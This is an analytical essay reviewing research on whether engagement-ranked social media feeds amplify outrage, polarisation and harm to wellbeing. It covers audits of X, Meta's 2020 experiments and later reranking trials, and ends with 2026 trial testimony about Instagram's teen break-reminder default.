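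Molly Crockett, who worked on the outrage study with Brady, has claimed more than its data show. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* quotes her as calling the amplification of moral outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". She may be right, but her team did not vary a business model or even a ranking formula. Neither study followed an author from a change in ranking, through the extra likes, to angrier tweets. The political parties that told Facebook they had turned negative after its 2018 feed change described that whole sequence, but they had a stake in the matter.

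### Engagement or Elon Musk?

The audit took place in February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Milli and colleagues cite a report by the news site Platformer, dated three days after they began collecting data, that Musk had created a special system to show people his tweets first. If so, some of the difference between the two feeds may have come from Musk's wishes rather than predicted engagement.

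Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the same data, counting accounts instead of tweets. They used 376 of the participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer people in the ranked feeds than in the chronological feeds, and the New York Times reached 33 fewer. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained readers.

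Musk's own tweets can't account for much of the extra anger. Even if every one had been extremely angry and had replaced a perfectly calm tweet, they would have had to fill nearly 5% of the ranked feeds to cause the whole rise in average anger. He made up about 1% of participant-account pairings, though some participants may have seen several of his tweets.

Musk's attention is harder to rule out as an explanation, because he tended to interact with provocative accounts. But Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts posting more "agitating" tweets, which stir up controversy or conflict, gained reach even after allowing for his attention. Accounts that simply posted more about politics lost reach. Right-leaning accounts gained the most in the raw figures, but that advantage disappeared once the analysis included agitation, Musk's attention and verification status. These are correlations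 across accounts, and software classified which tweets were agitating, but the results fit the idea that the ranking rewarded conflict more than any political position.

A separate team, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), reached a similar result at about the same time in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*. They found that tweets with no likes were 88% less visible under the ranking than in their baseline. They also found that the ranked feed favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets, according to the review of research in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

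Twitter's own randomised test partly supports the opposite conclusion. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes how Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich compared users on the ranked feed with users whom Twitter had assigned to a chronological one. A smaller proportion of the ranked tweets were "marginally abusive", but people on the ranked feed saw more abusive tweets in total. Both can happen if ranking leads people to read more tweets. In a hypothetical example, someone who reads 1,000 chronological tweets, 3% of them abusive, sees 30 abusive tweets. If the same person reads 1,500 tweets on the ranked feed and 2.4% are abusive, they see 36.

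This doesn't contradict the audit, because a person can be furious about a tax without abusing anyone. But it does show that "engagement ranking amplifies nastiness" is too broad. It also points to a gap in the audit. Milli and colleagues compared ten tweets with ten tweets, so their figures leave out any extra anger people encounter because the ranked feed keeps them online longer.

### Audits of X since the takeover

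Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a month after the audit, and became X that July. It later let accounts earn money from their posts, which gives them another reason to provoke people. The audit can't establish how X behaves now, but newer audits have found a similar bias.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 artificial users on X for just over three weeks, starting on election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 characters based on census and political survey data, and the language model GPT-4o played each one on 80 accounts. Every day, the model browsed both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed on each account, choosing whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

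Toxic posts made up about 5.4% of the ranked feed, compared with 3.9% without ranking. That is a 39% increase, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 70%. Left-leaning accounts got 80% more toxic posts from the ranking, while right-leaning accounts got no clear increase. Posts that set social groups against each other were 32% more common in the ranked feed.

All of these accounts were new, GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do, and the weeks after a presidential election are not typical. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding posts from strangers.

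In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by looking only at posts from accounts that people already followed, to see which ones the ranking promoted. They recruited 715 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and measured values such as caring, tradition and security in both the participants' own answers and the posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with a correlation of 0.30 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The posts that the ranking promoted from those accounts ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

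Epstein and colleagues think the reply button is the likely cause. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values, presumably because people reply to posts they want to argue with. Replies were under 7% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A few arguments could therefore shape a feed more than many likes, and they lead to more arguments.

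If this is right, part of the anger comes from a number that engineers can edit, like the comment weight that moved the quarrel about a road scheme above the holiday photograph. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts as much as ten likes. Other things being equal, that should weaken the effect, but the rest of the formula has also changed, and the data in these audits predate the new weights.

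The reply theory is still unproven. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test it. It also does not easily explain why Morosini's left-leaning artificial users got far more toxic posts, since they could not reply to anything. Opening replies to read them may send a similar signal, or the software may have treated these artificial users like the real left-leaning users they resembled.

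TikTok's ranking, according to 2021 reporting cited by Milli and colleagues, relied on predictions of how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. A feed that depends mostly on watch time gives arguments less of an advantage than Twitter's does, and may have different faults. The Twitter results are a reason to audit TikTok, Threads and Bluesky, but they don't reliably predict what those audits would find.

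### An imperfect baseline

All of these comparisons use the chronological feed to represent what people would see without ranking. But that feed favours accounts that post all day, and it depends on whom people follow, which ranking has already influenced. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Similarly, if someone followed angry accounts after finding them through the ranked feed, those accounts' tweets also appear in the chronological feed. If ranking has also led people to write angrier tweets, both feeds contain them. Both effects would make the audit understate how much ranking has amplified anger over the years.

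The sample may bias the results in the other direction. About 77% of Milli's participants leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. They were also willing to let a stranger's software read their Twitter page. Because each person served as their own comparison, an unusual sample can't create a difference where none exists, but it can change the size of the difference. If ranking shows more toxic posts to left-leaning users, as it did to Morosini's accounts, a mostly left-leaning sample will exaggerate the average. Somewhat reassuringly, hostility toward opponents increased for both left- and right-leaning participants.

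Readers also tend to overestimate anger. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and found that readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. The audit's scores for writers' anger are therefore probably too high in both feeds. The gap between the feeds is wrong only if readers overestimate anger more in the kind of tweet that ranking favours, which is quite possible. The audit's researchers got similar results when they used GPT-4 as a second judge, but it had only the text of the tweets, not the writers' own reports of how they felt.

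Readers' own anger is closer to what matters for wellbeing, and it rose less than the anger they saw in the tweets (0.27 SD against 0.47). A rise of 0.27 SD is about one step on the rating scale for one tweet in ten, and participants reported their anger immediately after reading. They also had to stop and judge every tweet, whereas someone using Twitter normally scrolls past most tweets and may remember only the one that made them furious.

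## Experiments that changed people's feeds

The Twitter audit recorded how people felt just after reading each tweet. To find out whether a feed has lasting effects, researchers have to change the feed people actually use and survey them days or months later. Several teams have done this, but few asked about wellbeing. Most were studying affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party's supporters than toward the other party's.

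### A chronological feed for three months

Meta and academics ran a group of experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the ranked feed.

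People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. The drop in incivility is consistent with the Twitter audit, in which ranking favoured hostile tweets. The rise in posts from untrustworthy sources suggests that Facebook's ranking had been keeping some of them out.

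After all this, Guess and colleagues could detect no difference between the groups in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a 2023 paper by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues from the same collaboration, describes a narrower change that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. David Lazer, who worked on both papers, told Fortune that people look for content that matches their views and that the algorithms make it easier to find.

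Another paper from the collaboration, published in Science Advances in July 2026, reported that most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods, and that removing those sources did not measurably change users' beliefs. In a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher praises the study's rigour but warns that technology companies may use it to clear themselves of blame.

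### The ranking changed during the study

Meta changed its ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were using it for comparison. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud by showing people less news from untrustworthy sources. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data from Meta to estimate the changes' effect, and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until the following March.

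Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could explain about 9 percentage points of that gap. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. The changes could have affected 51 of the study's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy posts by 24% on those days, the ranked feed would otherwise have contained about 68, and the gap would have been 32%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

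So Facebook's ordinary ranking may still have filtered out some bad sources, but less well than the paper implied. The dispute also weakens the finding on polarisation, because the study compared people with the chronological feed to people whose ranked feed Meta had temporarily cleaned up. The usual ranked feed might have done worse in that comparison. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system could give different results.

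Meta funded the original study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to Courthouse News. Bagchi and colleagues point out that scientists have to register such experiments in advance, but companies don't have to disclose changes to their ranking. A company could therefore improve its feed while researchers were studying it. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the disputed election was enough reason for Meta to take emergency measures.

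Their paper also cites claims by Facebook employees, from internal documents and interviews in Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, that the company later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth. If the employees are right, Facebook gave up a working remedy for misinformation for the reason critics of engagement metrics would predict.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed one element of the feed on X without the company's help. Science published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) give the details in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*.

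The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser during the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent the posts in their feeds to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to other participants' feeds. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

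The day after the experiment, participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Those who had seen more hostile posts gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79).

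Brief surveys inside the feed also measured emotions. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by 5.05 points (2.42 to 7.68) when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by 5.13 points (2.05 to 8.22) when they saw more. Sadness moved in the same directions, but calm and excitement did not change. By the final survey, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

Piccardi and colleagues equate two degrees with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called a shift of this size meaningful. But the comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the national trend has lasted for decades and nobody checked whether these participants still felt warmer a week later. The similar effects in the two groups are also puzzling. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw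 23% more, yet feelings moved by about the same amount. Either a few extra posts matter a great deal, or chance has distorted one of the estimates, which is possible because the intervals are wide.

Everyone in the experiment was using X's own ranking, so the experiment tested the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking. It also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. This suggests that ranking posts for engagement would favour politics in general, but would not particularly favour the most hostile posts.

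The preprint reports no significant change in visits, time on X, or rates of liking and reposting. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that the cleaner feeds slightly reduced time spent and likes.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026). Roughly a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off, which was not possible in the Meta experiment.

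Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, being assigned to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) (0.03 to 0.25) and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, turning it off changed none of these opinions.

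Gauthier and colleagues think the Meta experiment may have found no political effect because people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking. After the experiment on X, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Facebook's users had used ranked feeds for years by 2020, so turning the ranking off may have come too late to undo its effects.

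That explanation is plausible but untested on Facebook. On X, people who chose a chronological feed were also older and better educated than other users and used the site more often. Turning the ranking on and turning it off still had different effects after adjusting for such differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to losing it.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or wellbeing. Turning the ranking on lowered the wellbeing score by an estimated 0.03 SD. The range calculated from the reported P value runs from a loss of about 0.10 SD to a gain of about 0.04 SD, so a modest harm remains possible.

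### Five alternative rankings

The largest independent trial tested whether a feed could do better than the ones companies provide. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit new ranking systems, then tested three entries and two systems of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week.

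One system moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and a second also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth used replacements that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value, and a fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

| Outcome, all five systems combined | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
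|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| General wellbeing | −0.003 SD | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Time on Facebook, minutes a day | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Time on X, minutes a day | +0.32 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Time on Reddit, minutes a day | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.05 |

The wellbeing questions covered the previous two weeks and asked, for instance, how often people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The interval around the estimated effect is narrow, so these feeds almost certainly had no large effect on general wellbeing over the months of the trial. The questions about experiences were more closely tied to the product and asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected badly by something or seen content that was bad for the world. The new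 feeds did worse than the companies' own on these questions.

The systems that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of that decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. The news system also reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but a company that judged its feed by users' reported experiences would have had grounds to reject it.

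The evidence that the feeds reduced polarisation is weaker than the abstract suggests. Stray and colleagues highlight a drop of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, but on its own that drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They also planned to examine ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. However, all five systems moved polarisation in the same direction, and the drop is consistent with Piccardi's finding.

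The effects on engagement were very large by a platform's standards, although Stray and colleagues describe them as small. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in their desktop browsers, so losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of nearly 7%. Instagram, by comparison, approved a bundle of ranking changes for a 0.030% rise in visits. A Facebook product manager who launched a change that cut time spent by 7% could not expect a good performance review.

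On X, though, time spent rose by about 11%, and four of the five systems contributed to the increase. This suggests that X's engineers had not maximised time on the feed, since outsiders with a browser extension could increase it by promoting compassion and news. X may have been optimising for something else, such as use on phones, or its ranking may have been poorly tuned. Either way, gentler content does not reduce engagement on every feed.

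### Why some experiments find effects and others don't

The results look contradictory if each one is read as a verdict on "the algorithm", but the researchers made very different changes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | During the 2020 election | No detectable change |
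| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranking turned on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | About 2 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | 4–5 months for most | 0.027 SD less polarised |

On Facebook, a chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. All of these might divide people, so the changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts and left almost everything else in place, so there was no obvious change to offset the effect.

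The effect of changing a feed also depends on how much politics it contains. Political information and news were a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, so even a large change to that content left most of what they saw the same. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds had less than 5% political content, and on average 32% of the posts their participants saw were political. They would probably have found a smaller effect among people who use X to follow football.

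A one-week experiment found an effect and a three-month experiment didn't, so the length of the experiments doesn't explain the pattern. Short experiments may even be more likely to find an effect, because they survey people soon after they see the posts. People in Piccardi's reduced-exposure group felt 3.24 degrees warmer toward the other party when surveyed inside the feed, but 2.11 degrees warmer when surveyed the day after the experiment ended.

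Some of the disagreement may come only from imprecise estimates. The effect Stray and colleagues found is so small that most experiments would miss it. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning on X's ranking changed a combined score of affective polarisation and party loyalty by −0.004 SD. The P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD either way, so their experiment could have missed an effect as small as 0.027 SD. Its finding of no detectable change and the significant reduction in the other experiment are therefore compatible with the same underlying effect.

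The Meta and X experiments also ran at different times. All of the Meta experiments took place during one election, partly under emergency rules, and the experiments on X came after Elon Musk bought it. No team has run the same test on both companies' feeds in the same month, which would be needed to separate the effects of the platform from those of the period.

The trials agree more closely on wellbeing. Rearranging posts changed people's anger while they scrolled, but neither of the longer trials that measured general wellbeing found a change. Leaving the platform seems to do more. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. The participants' wellbeing improved, although they knew less about politics. The time people spend on a platform may therefore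 harm their wellbeing more than the order of its posts does. But people who give up Facebook know that they have and may expect to feel better, whereas most of Piccardi's participants didn't notice that anything had changed.

### What an experiment on individuals misses

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users, so publishers, politicians and ordinary users had no reason to write differently.

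Suppose a publisher gets 50,000 clicks from a hostile headline and 40,000 from a calm one, so it writes hostile headlines. If researchers give 1% of its readers a feed that halves clicks on hostile posts, the hostile headline loses only 250 clicks and the publisher has no reason to change. If the platform gave everyone that feed, the hostile headline would get only 25,000 clicks and the publisher would switch to calm ones. The experiment can measure the effect of showing readers fewer of the existing hostile headlines, but not what would happen if the publisher stopped writing them.

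Milli and colleagues raise this objection to the Meta experiment. It is a serious objection because Polish political parties and BuzzFeed both told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had affected what they posted. It also limits what can be concluded from another of the 2020 Meta experiments, in which researchers minimised reshares in people's feeds and, as Stray and colleagues note, found no effect on polarisation. Facebook's integrity staff had wanted to stop rewarding posts for predicted reshares in every user's feed. The experiment can't show whether that would have worked, because nearly everybody else kept resharing and publishers kept writing posts for them to reshare.

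Effects can also spread between the groups. If someone with a gentler feed shares fewer angry posts, their friends in the control group see fewer too. The two groups then look more alike, so the researchers underestimate the effect.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their trial did, because post authors would adapt and because the extension could not reach people's phones. They also believe the trial ran long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", since users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That can be true only of the participants, because the trial gave post authors nothing to adjust to. In a platform-wide change, authors might not adapt in the way the researchers hope. Once publishers learned that a language model was promoting compassion, some would write insincere posts in a compassionate style, as uploaders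 made misleading thumbnails when YouTube's ranking counted clicks.

Companies' own A/B tests, including long holdouts, also fail to measure effects on publishers whenever they split users at random, because both groups see posts from the same publishers. An engineer can therefore honestly report a success when a change raises engagement by 0.2% but, over the following year, makes publishers crueller.

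One way around the problem is to change the feed for an entire country, or for a community whose members mostly read one another, and compare it with similar places that keep the old feed. People who post there would then face the new incentives. But a platform has far fewer countries than users, and an election or a riot in one of them could obscure an effect of 0.03 SD. Outside researchers can't run such a trial with a browser extension, so they would need a company to cooperate and risk a whole country's engagement figures.

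## Instagram's time goals and break reminder in the 2026 trials

In 2026 Meta faced juries in several trials over claims that Facebook and Instagram harm children. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, which outside researchers cannot do. Outsiders can use the evidence to closely follow Instagram's decision about whether to turn on a break reminder for teenagers by default.

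The main witness on that decision was George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023. He testified in August 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, where a group of states was suing Meta. His evidence concerns the time teenagers spend on Instagram and has no bearing on whether the feed amplifies outrage.

### A reminder that almost nobody used

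Instagram introduced the reminder, called Take a Break, in 2021. It prompts people to pause after they have scrolled for a set time. It was opt-in until late 2024, so teenagers saw it only if they had turned it on.

One of Volichenko's first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the feature. Stanciuc (2026) reported his figures in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, as did the legal news service MLex (2026). Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) covers the figures that the states' lawyer put to Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018.

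| Figure | What it counts | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 in 1,000 | Regular teenage users who used the tool | Volichenko's testimony |
| Under 0.165% | Teenage users who turned it on and then took a break | His team's analysis |
| 0.2% | Uptake in a later review | Volichenko's testimony |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used it | Internal document shown to Mosseri |
| More than 90% | Users of the feature who kept it on | Mosseri's blog post from around the launch |

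The 1.8% figure is about eleven times the 0.165% figure. This could be partly because the higher figure includes people who turned the reminder on and then ignored it. The two figures may also come from different dates.

The last figure is compatible with any of the others. If 1.8% of 100,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 90% of those keep it, only 1,620 have it. A parent who read only the blog post could easily have thought that nearly all teenagers used it. Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing how few teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed the number.

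In Meta's surveys, only 33% of teenagers knew about Take a Break. If everyone who used it came from that third, between about 0.5% and 5.5% of the teenagers who knew about it used it, depending on which uptake figure is right. So lack of awareness can't be the main reason for the low uptake. Either most teenagers didn't want a reminder, or they never got round to turning one on.

Turning the reminder on by default would have helped to tell these apart, because anyone who disliked it could have turned it off. The test would still have been imperfect, because inertia would also have led some people to keep a reminder they found useless.

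### Where the core metrics came in

Concern about usage had shaped the reminder before anyone proposed a new default. According to MLex (2026), the jury saw 2023 documents in which Meta staff wrote that Instagram relied mainly on opt-in tools "due to constraints to minimize harm to the ecosystem" and described this strategy as ineffective at reducing problematic use. Instagram also limited how many people it told about the tools and waited a long time before telling the same person again, so the low awareness of them was partly the company's own choice.

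Volichenko's team wanted the reminder on by default for all teenagers but thought that was unrealistic to ask for, so it narrowed the proposal to users joining Instagram at 13. The team had given up most of what it wanted before any executive had to refuse it, and a record of rejected proposals would not include that concession.

Leadership also turned down the smaller proposal. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reported Volichenko's testimony that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." The core metrics he referred to were how long and how often people use Meta's products.

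He also said managers were afraid that if the default caused large declines, "multiple levels of leadership will have to report it up and explain why". This is the closest the trial came to showing how judging people by metrics can stop a safety feature. The prospect of explaining a decline to their bosses was enough to deter managers, so no promise of a bonus for teenage screen time was needed. Volichenko did not testify that anyone's rating or pay had depended on the decision.

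By Volichenko's account, several layers of management would have had to explain a drop in usage, but no one had to explain why a safety tool reached two teenagers in a thousand. When he worried about the low uptake, his manager told him not to, because the team existed partly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits.

A break reminder that works reduces time spent, so it is especially hard to approve under a guardrail on time spent. A company that applies the guardrail strictly will approve a reminder only if people ignore it or if those who take breaks come back often enough to make up the lost time. Facebook created a similar problem in 2020, when it required that a change meant to prevent hostile arguments not reduce comments by much.

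Volichenko described feared losses, not measured ones, but an invented example shows their possible scale. If newly joined 13-year-olds were 1 in 200 of Instagram's users and 1 in 15 of its teenage users, spent as long on the app as other users, and cut their time by 5% because of the reminder, total time on Instagram would fall by 0.025% and teenagers' time by 0.33%. Even the smaller drop would matter to a company that has approved a bundle of ranking changes for a 0.030% rise in visits, and the larger one would worry anyone with a goal for teenage usage.

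Some employees thought Meta was exaggerating what it would lose by treating teenagers differently. Lanier quotes an internal chat about the states' lawsuit from 24 October 2023. One employee wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing" for posts viewed and sessions, for teenagers as for everyone else. Others pointed out that nobody had asked Meta to build 30 tools, and one thought the company could do what its critics were actually asking "at very little topline cost". They were discussing the ranking, so that estimate doesn't apply directly to the break reminder. An A/B test of the reminder's default setting could have shown how much Meta would lose, but Volichenko complained that his team had little freedom to design and test features that would make a real difference.

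### How reliable is Volichenko's account?

Volichenko testified under a subpoena and had not appeared in the earlier trials. He said he had quit because the company did not share his values, so he was not a neutral witness. Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, opened cross-examination by establishing that Volichenko had worked for several technology companies and rarely stayed at one for more than two years. That job history is a weak reply to a specific claim about a rejected proposal, particularly when the 2023 documents give a similar reason for keeping the tools opt-in.

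The bigger difficulty is that he was a data scientist on the team for about eleven months and probably learned leadership's reasons from his managers. Executives may also have doubted that the reminder worked or thought it would annoy new users, and a manager passing on the decision might have mentioned only the metrics.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, confirmed part of the account when he conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the tools were off by default, SBS reported. Instagram therefore chose the opt-in design expecting fewer teenagers to use the tools.

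### Why the default changed in 2024

In late 2024 Instagram turned the reminder on by default for all teenagers as part of Teen Accounts, a package of protections. Mosseri testified that the reminder had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed it sooner. He also said the new default made the early uptake figures "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta had made the change only after the states sued in 2023.

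Fogu said instead that Teen Accounts grew out of a presentation his team prepared for Mosseri in the summer of 2023, a few months before the lawsuit. But the states' investigation was already well advanced by then, so the dates can't show whether Meta acted because of the presentation or the legal threat. Concern for core metrics did not permanently prevent the change, since Meta eventually accepted a broader version of the default than the one it had refused Volichenko's team. The effect of that change on teenagers' use of the app would show whether the earlier fears were justified.

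In a July 2023 chat, members of the wellbeing team complained that company lawyers were rewriting their strongest slides for that presentation. The lawyers changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. They also removed figures showing that teenagers were 1.5 times as likely as adults to see content about bullying, suicide and hate, and 2.5 times as likely to see content about eating disorders. One employee passed on an instruction to make sure the slides created no "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or the head of product.

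Mosseri said he had not known about this and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Fogu testified that figures removed from the start of the presentation appeared later in it, so Mosseri may have seen them anyway. Still, the chat suggests that employees had to clear figures about harm with the lawyers before showing them to Mosseri. They would have reported a drop in core metrics through the usual management chain.

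Other internal documents became public in unredacted court filings. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. It also set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who has linked social media to worsening mental health. This relates only indirectly to performance reviews. A company that declines to measure its effect on users' health can't set its engineers a goal for improving that effect or use it as a guardrail in their A/B tests.

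### Targets, forecasts and tracked numbers

Much of the argument in the trials was about whether Meta's executives had set goals for time spent. In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" of an earlier period, but said the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025), summarising court filings, quotes him as wanting teenagers' time spent to "be our top goal of 2017".

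Those were targets that staff were supposed to reach. A forecast is a number that planners expect, whether or not anyone is working toward it. Companies also track many numbers without setting targets or making forecasts for them. In principle, only a target gives an engineer a reason to build a feature that keeps people scrolling.

Sources differ on whether a later set of figures were projections or measurements. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes internal "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Çelebi (2026) presents the same figures as use that Meta had tracked. Daily Journal's description must be more accurate, because the plaintiff's lawyer showed Zuckerberg the figures in February 2026, before anyone could have measured that year's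 average.

The projected rise is 15% over three years, or slightly under 5% a year. If each of the 2 billion people who now use Instagram daily spent six more minutes on it, total use would increase by 200 million hours a day, a fifth of the 1 billion daily hours that YouTube once set as its goal for the whole site.

The 46-minute "milestone" could have been a forecast or a target. It was a target if a manager would get a worse rating for use staying at 40 minutes, and a forecast if planners would just correct their spreadsheet. Zuckerberg disputed that such benchmarks reflected an effort to maximise scrolling, but he was not asked to show what had happened to anyone who missed one.

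Volichenko's testimony suggests that the distinction between setting a target and tracking a metric can matter less in practice than it does in court. Even without a target for the time teenagers spent on the app, his leaders would protect it if they knew that someone above them was tracking it and would want any drop explained.

### Mosseri's own performance review

The most direct evidence of how Meta judged a senior executive is Mosseri's self-review for the second half of 2022, which the plaintiff's lawyers entered as Exhibit 1334 in Los Angeles. According to Lanier, Mosseri wrote that his primary goal was to keep Instagram "culturally relevant as measured by sessions time and sharing, particularly with teens". He also had a stretch goal of overtaking TikTok in time spent worldwide.

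Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, quotes the phrase slightly differently, as "measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". The versions differ on the word "sessions", but both include time and emphasize teenagers.

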